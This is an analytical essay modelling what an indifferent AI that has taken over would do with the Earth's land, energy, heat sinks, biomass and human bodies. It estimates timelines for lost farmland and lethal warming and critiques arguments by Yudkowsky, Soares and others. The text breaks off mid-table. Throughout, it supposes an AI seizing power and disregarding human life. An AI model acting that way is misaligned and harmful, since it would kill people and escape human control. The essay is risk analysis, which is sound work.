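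If this happens on enough farms, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises. At $720 a tonne, a wheat farmer can match the solar company's offer. Someone who eats 200 kilograms of wheat a year then pays $144 for it instead of $40. A person who earns $30,000 a year would hardly notice. A family of five that lives on $1,000 a year would need $720 for wheat alone, and might starve even though no one involved had broken the law.

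The economist Amartya Sen argued that much of the Bengal famine of 1943 happened this way. Wartime spending drove up the price of rice, and rural labourers whose wages did not keep up could no longer buy it.

The same can happen with electricity. Suppose an AI chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatt-hours every hour, and the owner rents the chip out for $3 an hour. Once the owner has bought the chip, it is worth running at any electricity price below $2 a kilowatt-hour, which is more than ten times what American households pay. If a shortage drove up the price, households would switch off before the chip's owner did.

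Most people would be at risk only if their wages were low, they owned little land or capital, and nobody shared the proceeds with them. Low wages are plausible once robots can do most jobs. If a $30,000 robot lasts four years and works nearly around the clock, it costs about a dollar an hour, plus power and repairs, and few employers would pay a person much more for the same work. Wages might not fall immediately, though. Binder expects investors to start by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The price of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might take factory jobs during the boom.

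The main reply to the outbidding argument is that people own the land and capital an AI would need, so its demand would make them rich. The landowner in the example collects $3,000 a year instead of $400. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. If everyone owned an equal share and could lease it at that rate, each would receive about $1,700 a year, twelve times the cost of their wheat at the higher price. They would spend some of it on food, which would keep some of the land in crops.

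The reply is right about people as a group, as long as they keep their property and can enforce their rights to it. It is much weaker for individuals, because most people in cities own no farmland and hundreds of millions own very little. Someone who sold a farm before rents rose would also miss most of the gain.

Whether those people could eat would depend on redistribution, such as a tax on land rents that paid everyone an income. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that a fully automated economy could produce that much within a decade or so. He is less confident that governments would share it. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and a state that no longer needed them might neglect them, as some rulers with oil revenue already do.

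After a takeover, an AI could take electricity without outbidding anyone, unless humans had made a bargain that still held. Existing power stations would be most valuable to it at the beginning, while it had few of its own. If its supply started at about the amount of electricity people use today, then after ten doublings that amount would be about a thousandth of its supply, and the AI would gain very little by taking it from people. Land is different because an AI can't make more of it as easily as it can build power stations.

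### How much land solar power would need

Since 800 TWh was about 3 percent of world electricity demand, the total is roughly 27,000 TWh a year. A solar plant in a sunny place produces about 100 kilowatt-hours a year for each square metre of ground. Each square metre receives around 2,200 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, but ordinary panels convert only about a fifth of what reaches them, and the rows need gaps to avoid shading one another. At that rate, meeting present world electricity demand would take solar plants covering 270,000 square kilometres, about the size of New Zealand.

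Deserts outside the polar regions cover about 25 million square kilometres. Farms cover about 48 million, roughly a third of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land.

| Electricity supply | Doublings from today | Land needed (million km²) | Compared with the land available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0 | 0.27 | 1% of the deserts |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.7 | 11% of the deserts |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 | All the deserts, and 4% of farmland |
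| 1,000 times | 10 | 270 | Nearly twice all the land on Earth |

The deserts are full after supply doubles about 6.5 times. If supply takes six years to quadruple, as in Binder's model, and then doubles every 14 months, that happens about 11 years after full automation begins. If supply doubled every month from the start, the deserts would be full in less than seven months.

These figures assume that solar panels on land supply all the electricity. Nuclear power would postpone the date. Replacing the oil, gas and coal that industry now burns would bring it forward, because electricity is only part of present energy use, and the switch would probably take up one or two of the 6.5 doublings. Panels that converted 30 percent of the sunlight and left no gaps would produce more than six times as much per square metre of ground, but the deserts would then last for only just under three more doublings.

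An AI might use some farmland before it had filled the deserts. Deserts are sunny and mostly empty, but dust covers the panels, and some industrial regions, including most of Europe, have no large desert nearby. The first few thousand panels might take fewer resources to install in a field next to a factory or an existing power line. But Binder's short-lived plastic panels would take only about ten days to generate the energy used to build them, even with 1,000 kilometres of power lines. If an AI could move power that far for so little energy, it would have little reason to prefer a wheat field to a desert a few hundred kilometres away, and it might leave most farms alone while there was desert to spare.

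That protection would last only about two years after the deserts were full, even if the AI cleared all the forests, scrub and other unfarmed land before taking any farms. Together with the deserts, that land covers about 86 million square kilometres. Filling it would take 1.8 more doublings than filling the deserts alone, or about two years at a doubling time of 14 months.

### The least land that could feed and house everyone

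People could survive on much less land than they farm now. About two-thirds of farmland is pasture, which supplies a small share of the world's calories, and a good deal of cropland grows animal feed and fuel.

One published estimate of the minimum is over 5 percent of the world's land, assuming everyone lived at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, 8.3 billion people would need 6.4 million square kilometres, which is 4.3 percent of all land, or about 6 percent excluding ice and barren ground. The published estimate is therefore roughly right.

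Bangladesh's population density is averaged over the whole country, so it already accounts for the country's own fields. It leaves out the farmland abroad that grows Bangladesh's imports, which include most of its wheat and cooking oil. That farmland probably covers an area about a third the size of Bangladesh, and adding it raises the world total to about 8.5 million square kilometres. Even that may be too low, since Bangladesh has fertile, well-watered soil and many of its farmers harvest two or three crops a year.

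An estimate based on food gives a similar answer. A person needs about a million kilocalories a year, allowing for waste. A hectare of cereals at today's average yield provides about 14 million, enough for 14 people, but people also need beans, oil and vegetables, which generally yield fewer calories per hectare. A tenth of a hectare per person is a reasonable allowance for a plain diet with almost no meat. Feeding 8.3 billion people would then take 8.3 million square kilometres, about half of present cropland. Housing them at 10,000 people per square kilometre, the density of a crowded city, would take another 0.8 million.

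| Assumption | Farmland (million km²) | Housing (million km²) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diet, average yields | 8.3 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Plain diet, twice the average yields | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3% |

The lower figure is close to the smallest area that could work with ordinary farming. Every field would need good soil, reliable water and plenty of fertiliser, so people would also need to keep some of the fertiliser industry. Greenhouses and food from factories could use less land but much more energy. A reserve of desert and mountain would not work at any size, and the flat, watered land that farming needs is also easy to build on.

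Keeping 6 percent of the land would save everyone only if people had time to adjust. Farmers would have to replace pasture and feed crops with grain and beans, and billions of people might have to move. An AI that went straight from the deserts to the farms and kept doubling its panels every 14 months would reduce farmland from 48 million to 8.3 million square kilometres in about 19 months, long enough for one or two harvests in most of the world.

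## Air and oceans as places to put heat and waste

Any machines an AI built would give off heat, and those that ran on coal or gas would also give off carbon dioxide. Nobody owns the air and the oceans, so they are among the cheapest resources to use, ahead of most mines and oil fields, and an AI would put heat and waste into them from its first day.

Governments can make it expensive to put waste into the air or oceans. If a power company can capture its carbon dioxide for $70 a tonne, and the government charges $90 for every tonne released, the company will capture the gas. After an AI takeover, nobody would collect the charge, so releasing the gas would cost nothing, and an indifferent AI would release it. People also can't physically shut others out of the air, as they can by locking a warehouse full of zinc.

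Some writers think waste is more dangerous to people than the deliberate taking of resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano wrote that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and "incidentally kill a lot of people". He thought that burning living things for energy would speed up its growth only negligibly by comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also expects industrial expansion to kill people as a by-product if the AIs in power have no reason to keep them alive. He puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity after a takeover at about 25 percent.

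Greenblatt's figure only partly supports the danger of waste, because it also covers an AI that takes apart the biosphere or the planet. Christiano thinks war between AIs is more likely to kill people than indifference is. Both guess that keeping people alive would delay an AI by about a month, so even slight concern for people might prevent the harm. Neither calculates how soon an AI with no concern for people would make the Earth too hot.

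### How soon heat would build up

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 238 watts per square metre, roughly 6,000 times as much. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares the 0.04 watts with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases from human activity add.

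Heat from today's data centres is trivial on a global scale. Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, warns about the heat AI will generate and describes a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will draw 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 1/9,000 of the world's energy use. The three gas plants that Meta's supplier is building for the site matter more for their carbon dioxide than for their heat. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that exhaust heat could explain at most 3 percent of the warming that one paper reported on land around data centres.

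At Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, energy use would double six times in about seven years, reaching 64 times its current level. The heat would then slightly exceed 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. After about 15 years, or 12.6 doublings, it would equal all of that sunlight.

A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth would therefore warm until it was radiating the extra heat as fast as machines released it. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as

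Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where *Q* is the added heat in watts per square metre and *T*₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvins (15 °C). For small amounts of heat, this gives about 0.3 °C of warming per watt.

The formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and, by the usual central estimate, would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C. That is about 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, which is the better figure to use here. It excludes slower changes such as the melting of Greenland's ice, which the US National Academies treat as a separate kind of sensitivity that acts over millennia.

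| Doublings of energy use | Years at steady growth | Added heat (watts per m²) | Eventual warming without feedbacks | Eventual warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.8 °C | 2 °C |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 °C | 4 °C |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 °C | 8 °C |
| 9 | 11 | 20 | 6 °C | 16 °C |
| 12.6 | 15 | 238 | 54 °C | Higher still |

The estimates with feedbacks are less reliable for larger warming, because scientists have tested the 0.8 figure mainly on changes of a few degrees.

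The oceans take time to warm, so all these temperatures would be delayed. A rough calculation that counts only the top 70 metres of the sea and some leakage into deeper water suggests that the warming at any moment would be about a fifth of what that level of heat would eventually cause. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, energy use grows fivefold in a little under three years, so the oceans would delay the temperature in each row of the table by about that long. Land would warm sooner than the sea. The slow start of an automated economy would add nearly four years to the delay.

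Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at the boiling point of water and find that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years. They leave the natural greenhouse effect out of their equations, which makes this date four or five years too late. They also assume that the Earth warms immediately, but heating all the oceans to boiling point would take about 140 years, even with as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans as one way that expansion might kill people, but air temperatures would kill them long before the oceans boiled.

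### How much warming people could survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that nobody could survive long exposure to a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, because the body could not shed its own heat. They found that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming. With 11 to 12 °C of warming, the places where most people now live would pass it.

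Real limits are lower. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used laboratory tests in which healthy young adults began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C while barely moving. About six hours in such conditions can cause serious illness or death. With 4 °C of global warming, 2.7 billion people would spend at least 56 hours a year above the measured limit, and the Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah would be above it for about 2,400 hours a year. Many older and sicker people die at lower temperatures. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes deaths at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C in the European heat wave of 2003.

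These studies measure warming from pre-industrial temperatures, and the Earth has already warmed by about 1.4 °C. At 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, machines would have to add 3.3 watts per square metre to bring total warming to 4 °C, and about 13 to bring it to 12 °C. Energy use would reach those levels after 6.4 and 8.4 doublings. With the slow start and the oceans taken into account, total warming would reach 4 °C about 14 years after full automation began and 12 °C about 16 years after.

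Uncertainty about the climate barely changes these dates. If there were no feedbacks at all, people would have about 20 months longer.

Air conditioning could keep people alive at any of these temperatures, as long as they had electricity and the AI did not take it, but crops and most farm animals would still be outdoors. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, because species that depend on one another die out together. For most people, food would probably run out before the air outside became deadly.

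Local heating can also differ greatly from the averages. If all the machines were on land, a worldwide average of 2.4 watts per square metre would mean about 8 watts per square metre of land. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) explains that the same amount of heat can warm one city much more than another. People living near a large cluster of factories could be in danger years before the rest of the world.

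### Which energy sources add heat

Burning fuel, splitting atoms or fusing them releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. A power plant in space that beams its output to the ground brings in energy that would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

Suppose a square metre of desert receives 250 watts of sunlight on average, and the sand absorbs 65 percent of it, or about 163 watts. A dark solar panel absorbs 90 percent, or 225 watts, and turns 50 of those into electricity. The electricity becomes heat wherever machines use it, so all 225 watts warm the Earth. The sand would have absorbed most of that anyway, so the panel adds only about 62 watts.

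Here is how that compares with other sources, assuming typical efficiencies:

| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, or fusion that drives steam turbines | About 3 |
| Coal | 2.5, plus carbon dioxide |
| Gas | 1.8, plus carbon dioxide |
| Power beamed from space | 1.2 |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.25 |
| Solar panels on darker farmland | 0.5 |
| Wind and water | Almost none |

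Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal panels, which would reflect nothing and turn all the light into usable power, would add 0.3 units of heat per unit of power. Today's panels add more because they have to darken much more ground for the same output. Desert solar power still adds less than half as much heat per unit of electricity as nuclear power, so an AI using solar could double its electricity use a little over one more time before adding the same amount of heat.

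Ordinary solar plants would run out of land before they made the Earth lethally hot. Filling the deserts with them would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C. Covering all the world's land would warm it by about 3 °C and leave no room for farms. So an AI that relied on ground solar would threaten people mainly by taking farmland. One that used fusion or power from space would need much less land, so people could keep farming until the heat ruined their farms.

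### Carbon dioxide from coal and gas

By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, coal holds about 90 percent of the energy in the world's coal, oil and gas, and could meet all human energy needs at today's rate of use for about 900 years.

According to the National Academies, warming over a few decades is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have released. A common estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes a year. If industry kept its present mix of fuels and grew at 0.59 a year, the results would be:

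| Years of steady growth | Total carbon dioxide released (billion tonnes) | Warming from the carbon dioxide | Eventual warming from the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 0.5 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 7 | 3,900 | 1.8 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 8 | 7,200 | 3.2 °C | 3.5 °C |

The two kinds of warming are about equal, even though carbon dioxide is far more important today. Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, calculated that the heat from burning fossil fuels was 1.7 percent as strong as the warming effect of the accumulated carbon dioxide. The balance is different in the boom because carbon dioxide traps heat year after year, while the heat from a fire escapes to space fairly soon. In an economy that doubled every 14 months, the average tonne of carbon dioxide from the boom would have been in the air, trapping heat, for less than two years.

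Zhang and Caldeira also found that the carbon dioxide from a new power plant takes just under half a year to warm the Earth as strongly as the plant's heat does. If industry doubled every month, most of its carbon dioxide would be too recent to have trapped much heat, so the direct heat would be the larger problem.

Compared with nuclear power, burning coal and gas would bring the dangerous temperatures forward by about a year and make them last longer. The air is a flow sink for heat, which constantly escapes to space, but closer to a stock sink for carbon dioxide, which the oceans and rocks remove very slowly. The Earth would begin to cool if an AI shut down its nuclear plants or moved them to space, but if it shut down its coal plants, their carbon dioxide would remain. Over its lifetime, each tonne would trap more than 100,000 times the heat released by burning the fuel that produced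 it. A few years of coal-powered growth could therefore leave people with a hot planet for centuries after the AI had gone elsewhere.

Loss of oxygen is a much smaller danger. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates would use about 4 percent of the oxygen in the air. Breathing would then be about as hard as it is now at 350 metres above sea level.

### Whether an AI would avoid the harm

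An AI could offset some of the heat by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, sunshades in space and moving the Earth to a wider orbit. After six doublings, a sunshade would have to block about 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would need an area about the size of Peru. It would have to block more than 8 percent after nine doublings and about a third after eleven, when crops would suffer from the shade. Shading could therefore give people perhaps three or four more doublings, or about four years. It would also reduce the output of solar panels on the ground.

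Radiators could send some heat directly to space, but the atmosphere absorbs much of what they give off. In clear, dry air, perhaps a quarter of the heat from a surface at 130 °C would reach space. If a quarter of all waste heat escaped this way, the dangerous temperatures would arrive about six months later. A tenfold cut in waste heat would delay them by only about four years.

Heat also harms machines, so an indifferent AI would have some reason of its own to keep the Earth cool, but only a weak one at the temperatures that kill people. Computer chips can run at 80 °C. A power station that uses steam at 327 °C can turn at most 50 percent of the heat into electricity when its surroundings are at 27 °C, and 48 percent when they are at 39 °C. So 12 °C of warming would reduce the output of such plants by about 4 percent and require some extra cooling for the chips, a loss far smaller than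 what the AI would gain by doubling its industry again.

Machines could have a much higher heat limit than people. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots if 5 percent of incoming sunlight powered them. Getting the same power from fusion would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre and eventually warm the Earth by about 16 °C. The research note treats heat as a barrier only if industry produces significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. Energy production would reach that level four or five doublings after outdoor heat had become deadly in most places where people live.

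Moving industry to space would avoid the problem, because a factory in orbit radiates its heat away from the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that several companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, partly for the constant sunlight and easier cooling. An AI might go there for the same reasons. But to stop heating the Earth after the seventh doubling without slowing its growth, it would have to build as much industry in space in the next 14 months as it had ever built on the ground. It would need to start preparing well before then, while the heat was still doing almost no harm to its own machines.

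## Living matter and human bodies

Heat and lost farmland would kill people as a side effect of industry. The best-known claim in the debate, however, is that an AI would use people's bodies as raw material. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate you to be dangerous, because "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". If so, human bodies have a place in the cheapest-first order of extraction, as copper ore and wheat fields do.

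Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* turns the slogan into an argument about energy. Animals eat plants because plants store energy, and an AI could burn both for the same reason, if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Soares adds that the extra energy would let the AI send out probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

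### How much energy living things hold

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every kind of organism. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, uncertain by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Plants make up 450 billion tonnes, most of it in trunks and stems. Roughly 15 percent of the total is deep underground, mainly as bacteria in aquifers and beneath the sea floor, and would be useless as fuel. About 320 billion tonnes is above ground.

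Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, put the energy in living matter at 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, which gives 19.2 zettajoules (ZJ) for all living things. A zettajoule is 10²¹ joules, somewhat more energy than the world uses in a year. Sunlight arrives at an average of 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe (Quanta Magazine, *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy*, 2025), so the Earth intercepts 19.2 ZJ in about 31 hours.

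| Store of energy | Energy (ZJ) | Time for the Earth to intercept as much sunlight | Time it would meet present world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 0.004 | 23 seconds | 2 days |
| All crops | 0.35 | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| Recoverable oil | 9 | 15 hours | 15 years |
| Living matter above ground | 11 | 18 hours | 18 years |
| All living matter | 19 | 31 hours | 30 years |
| Coal | 570 | 38 days | 900 years |

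The coal figure comes from Nachtrieb and Smith. Schramski and colleagues put all recoverable fossil fuels below 40 ZJ, because they count only what companies could profitably extract today. On either figure, the forests hold a substantial amount of energy by the standards of present industry, slightly more than the remaining oil.

Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. The living matter on an average square metre of land holds about 110 million joules, which equals just under four days of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere or about seven days at the ground. If the AI wanted electricity, a power station could convert perhaps 30 percent of the energy in wood, and a solar panel about 20 percent of the energy in sunlight. Burning the living matter would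 then give as much electricity as a solar panel of the same area produces in almost exactly ten days. For a wheat field, the figure would be about two days.

So Soares remembered roughly correctly. But the wood can be burned only once, and a solar panel on the same square metre has produced more energy in total by the eleventh day.

### Forests as an early fuel

An AI with an industry the size of today's could fuel it for 18 years with the living matter above ground. If the industry's energy use grew at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, the same fuel would last about four years.

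The AI could not cut the trees that fast at first. People now harvest about 4 billion cubic metres of wood a year, including firewood, which contains roughly a billion tonnes of carbon. Clearing 320 billion tonnes of carbon in four years would require 80 times that rate and far more power stations to burn the wood. A commenter on Soares's essay made a similar point about "legwork", saying that an AI has a limited number of machines at any moment and that burning the more remote parts of the biosphere might not be the best use of them.

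Delay makes the forests less valuable to the AI. After five doublings of energy use, everything alive above ground would supply its industry for less than seven months, and after ten doublings, for six days. Christiano's view that burning living things would barely speed an AI up is therefore right for an AI several years into its expansion, but the amount of energy is too large to dismiss easily for one that has just taken over.

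Coal is usually a cheaper fuel than wood, which is a better reason to doubt that the forests would be used early. Coal holds about 50 times as much energy in total as the living matter above ground, and it lies in thick seams that machines can dig from one place. Living wood is about half water and spread thinly over the land. Britain's largest power station, Drax, switched from coal to wood pellets with the help of large subsidies. Robots would reduce the cost of mining as well as logging.

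Some forests would still burn early. With demand doubling every year or so, an AI would start using several sources at once, and wood near an existing power station could be among the first. An AI might also clear a forest because it wanted the ground. If a hectare of dense forest has 100 tonnes of carbon above ground, burning it would generate about 290 megawatt-hours of electricity. In a sunny climate, a solar plant on the cleared hectare would produce about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it would match the output from the wood in three or four months. An AI that had already felled the trees to make room would probably burn them, as another commenter suggested, to get a quick boost "and then put solar panels on top".

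But deserts have no trees to clear, and an AI running on solar power would not run out of desert until about 11 years after full automation. If all its energy use had grown in step with its electricity use, its energy supply would by then be nearly a hundred times today's. At that rate of use, the wood in all the world's forests would add about two months of energy.

Human history also suggests that land is the main motive for clearing forests. Schramski and colleagues estimate that living things held about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon 2,000 years ago, so people have since removed almost half. People burned plenty of the wood, but the paper attributes the loss mainly to changes in land use, such as turning forest into fields. An AI would have even more reason to replace plants. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that all the world's plants, plankton and solar panels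 together use about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface, while a solar panel converts 20 percent of the sunlight that reaches it.

Burning all living matter above ground would release almost 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warm the Earth by about half a degree. Losing the crops, which hold only 2 percent of the carbon in plants, would harm people much more than the warming.

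### The energy in a human body

*Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (Cole, 2017) adds up the fat and protein in an average man's body, using published chemical analyses of four men. A 66-kilogram man contains about 144,000 kilocalories, or 600 million joules, which is roughly what he eats in two months. Allowing for children and lighter adults, the world's 8.3 billion people contain about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules.

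Cole asked whether prehistoric people ate one another for nutrition. Cole doubts that they hunted each other for food, because a mammoth's muscles held about 110 times as much energy as a man's, and people can fight back, run away and outthink a pursuer.

A similar calculation applies to robots. Burning an average body would generate at most 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and less after subtracting the energy needed to dry it. At the $30 a megawatt-hour used earlier for solar power, that electricity would be worth at most $1.20. Binder values a robot's labour at $30 an hour early in the expansion, so a robot that spent more than two and a half minutes on the job would have produced more value doing other work. Even if its time were worth only the cost of the machine, about $1 an hour, it would have to find a person, overcome them and carry them to a power station in little more than an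 hour to break even.

Soares's test compares energy gained with energy used, but it omits machine time. A robot that draws 500 watts could chase someone for three days and still gain more energy than it used, but it could have spent those three days building other robots. While the AI's industry is growing quickly, the lost machine time matters more than the energy used.

Food stores would be a much better target than human bodies. The world's grain reserves, about 850 million tonnes, hold around three times the energy of all human bodies. The grain is already dry, and much of it sits in silos beside railways and ports. American distilleries already turn more than a third of the country's maize into ethanol, which is burned as fuel. An AI short enough of energy to consider burning people would have emptied the silos long before, and people would go hungry within months.

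### The atoms

Yudkowsky's slogan is about atoms, which have uses besides energy. An AI might want carbon for plastics or very small machines, and nitrogen or phosphorus for chemicals. The amounts below are in billions of tonnes, and those for nitrogen and phosphorus in living things are rough.

| Element | In all living things | Elsewhere | In all human bodies | Time for present industry to produce as much as human bodies hold |
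|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 550 | 900 in the air, 38,000 in the sea, tens of millions in rock | 0.06 | 4 days of coal mining |
| Nitrogen | About 10 | 4 million in the air | 0.01 | A month of ammonia production |
| Phosphorus | 1 to 3 | 40 in phosphate deposits, 90 in the sea, millions in ordinary rock | 0.004 | 7 weeks of phosphate mining |

Phosphorus is the only one of the three for which living things hold a noticeable share of the easily reached supply. Schramski and colleagues point out that it has no substitute in farming and that nobody can manufacture it. Machines need far less phosphorus than farming does, though some batteries contain it, and an AI that stopped making fertiliser could use everything the world's phosphate mines produce.

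Human bodies contain very little of the metals that industry uses most. All living people together contain about 30,000 tonnes of iron, less than the world's steelworks produce in ten minutes.

The order in which an AI would extract resources depends on their concentration as well as their abundance. Dry wood is about half carbon, while a factory would have to process several thousand tonnes of air to get one tonne of carbon. An AI that wanted carbon would choose wood over air for the same reason that it might choose copper wire over copper ore. But coal, which is mostly carbon, would be more convenient than wood or air.

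Soares uses a comparison with cows and horses to argue that a capable AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. But an AI could build a better trading partner out of coal and sand, and it would gain almost nothing by starting with a person.

### What people use is worth far more

An AI could get at most 40 kilowatt-hours from burning a person. Solar panels on 0.6 hectares of sunny land, one person's share of the world's farmland, would generate that much in just over half an hour and would keep generating power for as long as they lasted.

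The same is true of energy use. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* estimates that human society takes about 30 trillion watts from plant growth, mostly for food, animal feed and wood. At that rate, people take as much energy from plants every day and a half as their own bodies contain. They use the same amount in fuel and electricity every two or three days.

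Soares mentions that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. In 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Tractors and lorries made the animals unnecessary, and farmers used the land for other crops. Many of the unwanted horses went to slaughter, and some became pet food. Their owners gave them up because they no longer wanted to feed them, not to get the meat, although the carcasses were worth a little.

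If an indifferent AI killed people for resources, it would probably do so for similar reasons, because they were living on or using the fields, power stations or water it wanted. Securing people's land and electricity would therefore remove nearly all of the resource motive, whereas a plan that only protected them from being used as raw material would miss most of the danger. The AI might also kill people because they could threaten it, which is a separate motive.

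### Whether a tiny gain would be enough

Yudkowsky's reply about sunlight also applies to anyone reassured by these small numbers. On the website for his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* extends the reply to people's energy needs. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, but you don't, because you have no reason to. Likewise, an AI that gave no weight to human life would not spare 800 gigawatts to keep people's bodies running if it had any other use for the power.

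The reply is correct about an AI that is truly indifferent, and no figure for the energy in a body can refute it. But the 800-gigawatt example is about upkeep. Over a year, that much power adds up to six times the energy stored in all human bodies, so the example supports the view that people are at risk mainly because of what they use.

A tiny gain would give an AI reason to harvest human bodies only if its machines couldn't gain more by spending the time on something else. In *Transcript*, a record of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky said that consuming the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface would give an AI an "initial early advantage", letting it colonise the universe slightly sooner. That is plausible for coal and some forests, but it doesn't hold for human bodies, because sending robots to collect people at that stage would slow the expansion down.

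The calculation could change once the AI had filled the Earth with machines and had little left for another robot to do. It might then collect material from sources that were previously too poor to be worth a robot's time, including scrubland, peat and human bodies. By then it would already have covered the farms, so most people would have starved before the AI had any use for their atoms.

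## Sunlight, asteroids and planets

If an AI covered the whole Earth with solar panels, it would collect less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Because the rest misses the planet, some people expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone.

### What the $77 comparison establishes

Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing Earth's sunlight to a small part of a billionaire's fortune. Earth receives (*R*/2*d*)² of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, where *R* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of $170 billion, roughly Bernard Arnault's fortune, is $77. Just as Arnault does not send people $77 merely because he can afford to, an AI would not leave the gap unless it wanted something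 on Earth to have light.

A real gap would have to let through more sunlight than this. The Sun is over 100 times as wide as the Earth, so the light that reaches Earth from across the Sun's face passes through a broad region. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across and would let through about 1/70,000 of the Sun's light. On Arnault's scale, that is more than $2 million. An AI could recover nearly all of this light by putting more collectors farther out to catch what missed the Earth. The argument does not depend on the amount, because an AI with no interest in Earth would have no reason to give up either amount.

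Yudkowsky calls the comparison narrow. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, so whether he wants it matters far more than his $170 billion. Likewise, the size of the solar system does not by itself protect people, and the comparison doesn't settle whether an AI would care about them at all. If it did care, Yudkowsky adds, the solar system would hardly need to be large, since the sunlight that falls on Earth is already about 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts that run human bodies. He also doubts that people could buy their sunlight, because an AI could probably get whatever they offered more cheaply elsewhere.

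The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky sketches two reasons to expect this. Training might leave an AI with a hundred unrelated goals, and if even one of them always benefits from a little more energy, enclosing the Sun would be worthwhile. An AI with modest goals might also build a more ambitious successor as a way to meet them. Both reasons are plausible, but he offers them as outlines of a longer technical argument.

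The comparison also applies only to an AI that is already enclosing the Sun. An AI would have to expand enormously to get that far, and what happened to people in the meantime would depend on whether resources in space or on Earth took less effort to use.

### Whether space is cheaper at the start

People have known for decades that asteroids contain vast amounts of metal, but they still mine iron ore in Western Australia because bringing metal back from an asteroid costs far too much. An AI could bring it back more cheaply than people can, but it could also run strip mines more cheaply. Suppose a unit of metal costs 10 from Earth and 30 from space. If better robots halve both costs, metal from space still costs three times as much. Space becomes the cheaper source only if its costs fall much faster than Earth's. For example, if the cost from space fell by 90 percent while the cost from Earth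 halved, a unit would cost 3 from space and 5 from Earth.

The cost most likely to fall that fast is the cost of launching things. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts it at about $1,500 a kilogram today. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $1,200 and weigh 17.6 kilograms for each kilowatt they supply continuously over five years. Adding the launch gives:

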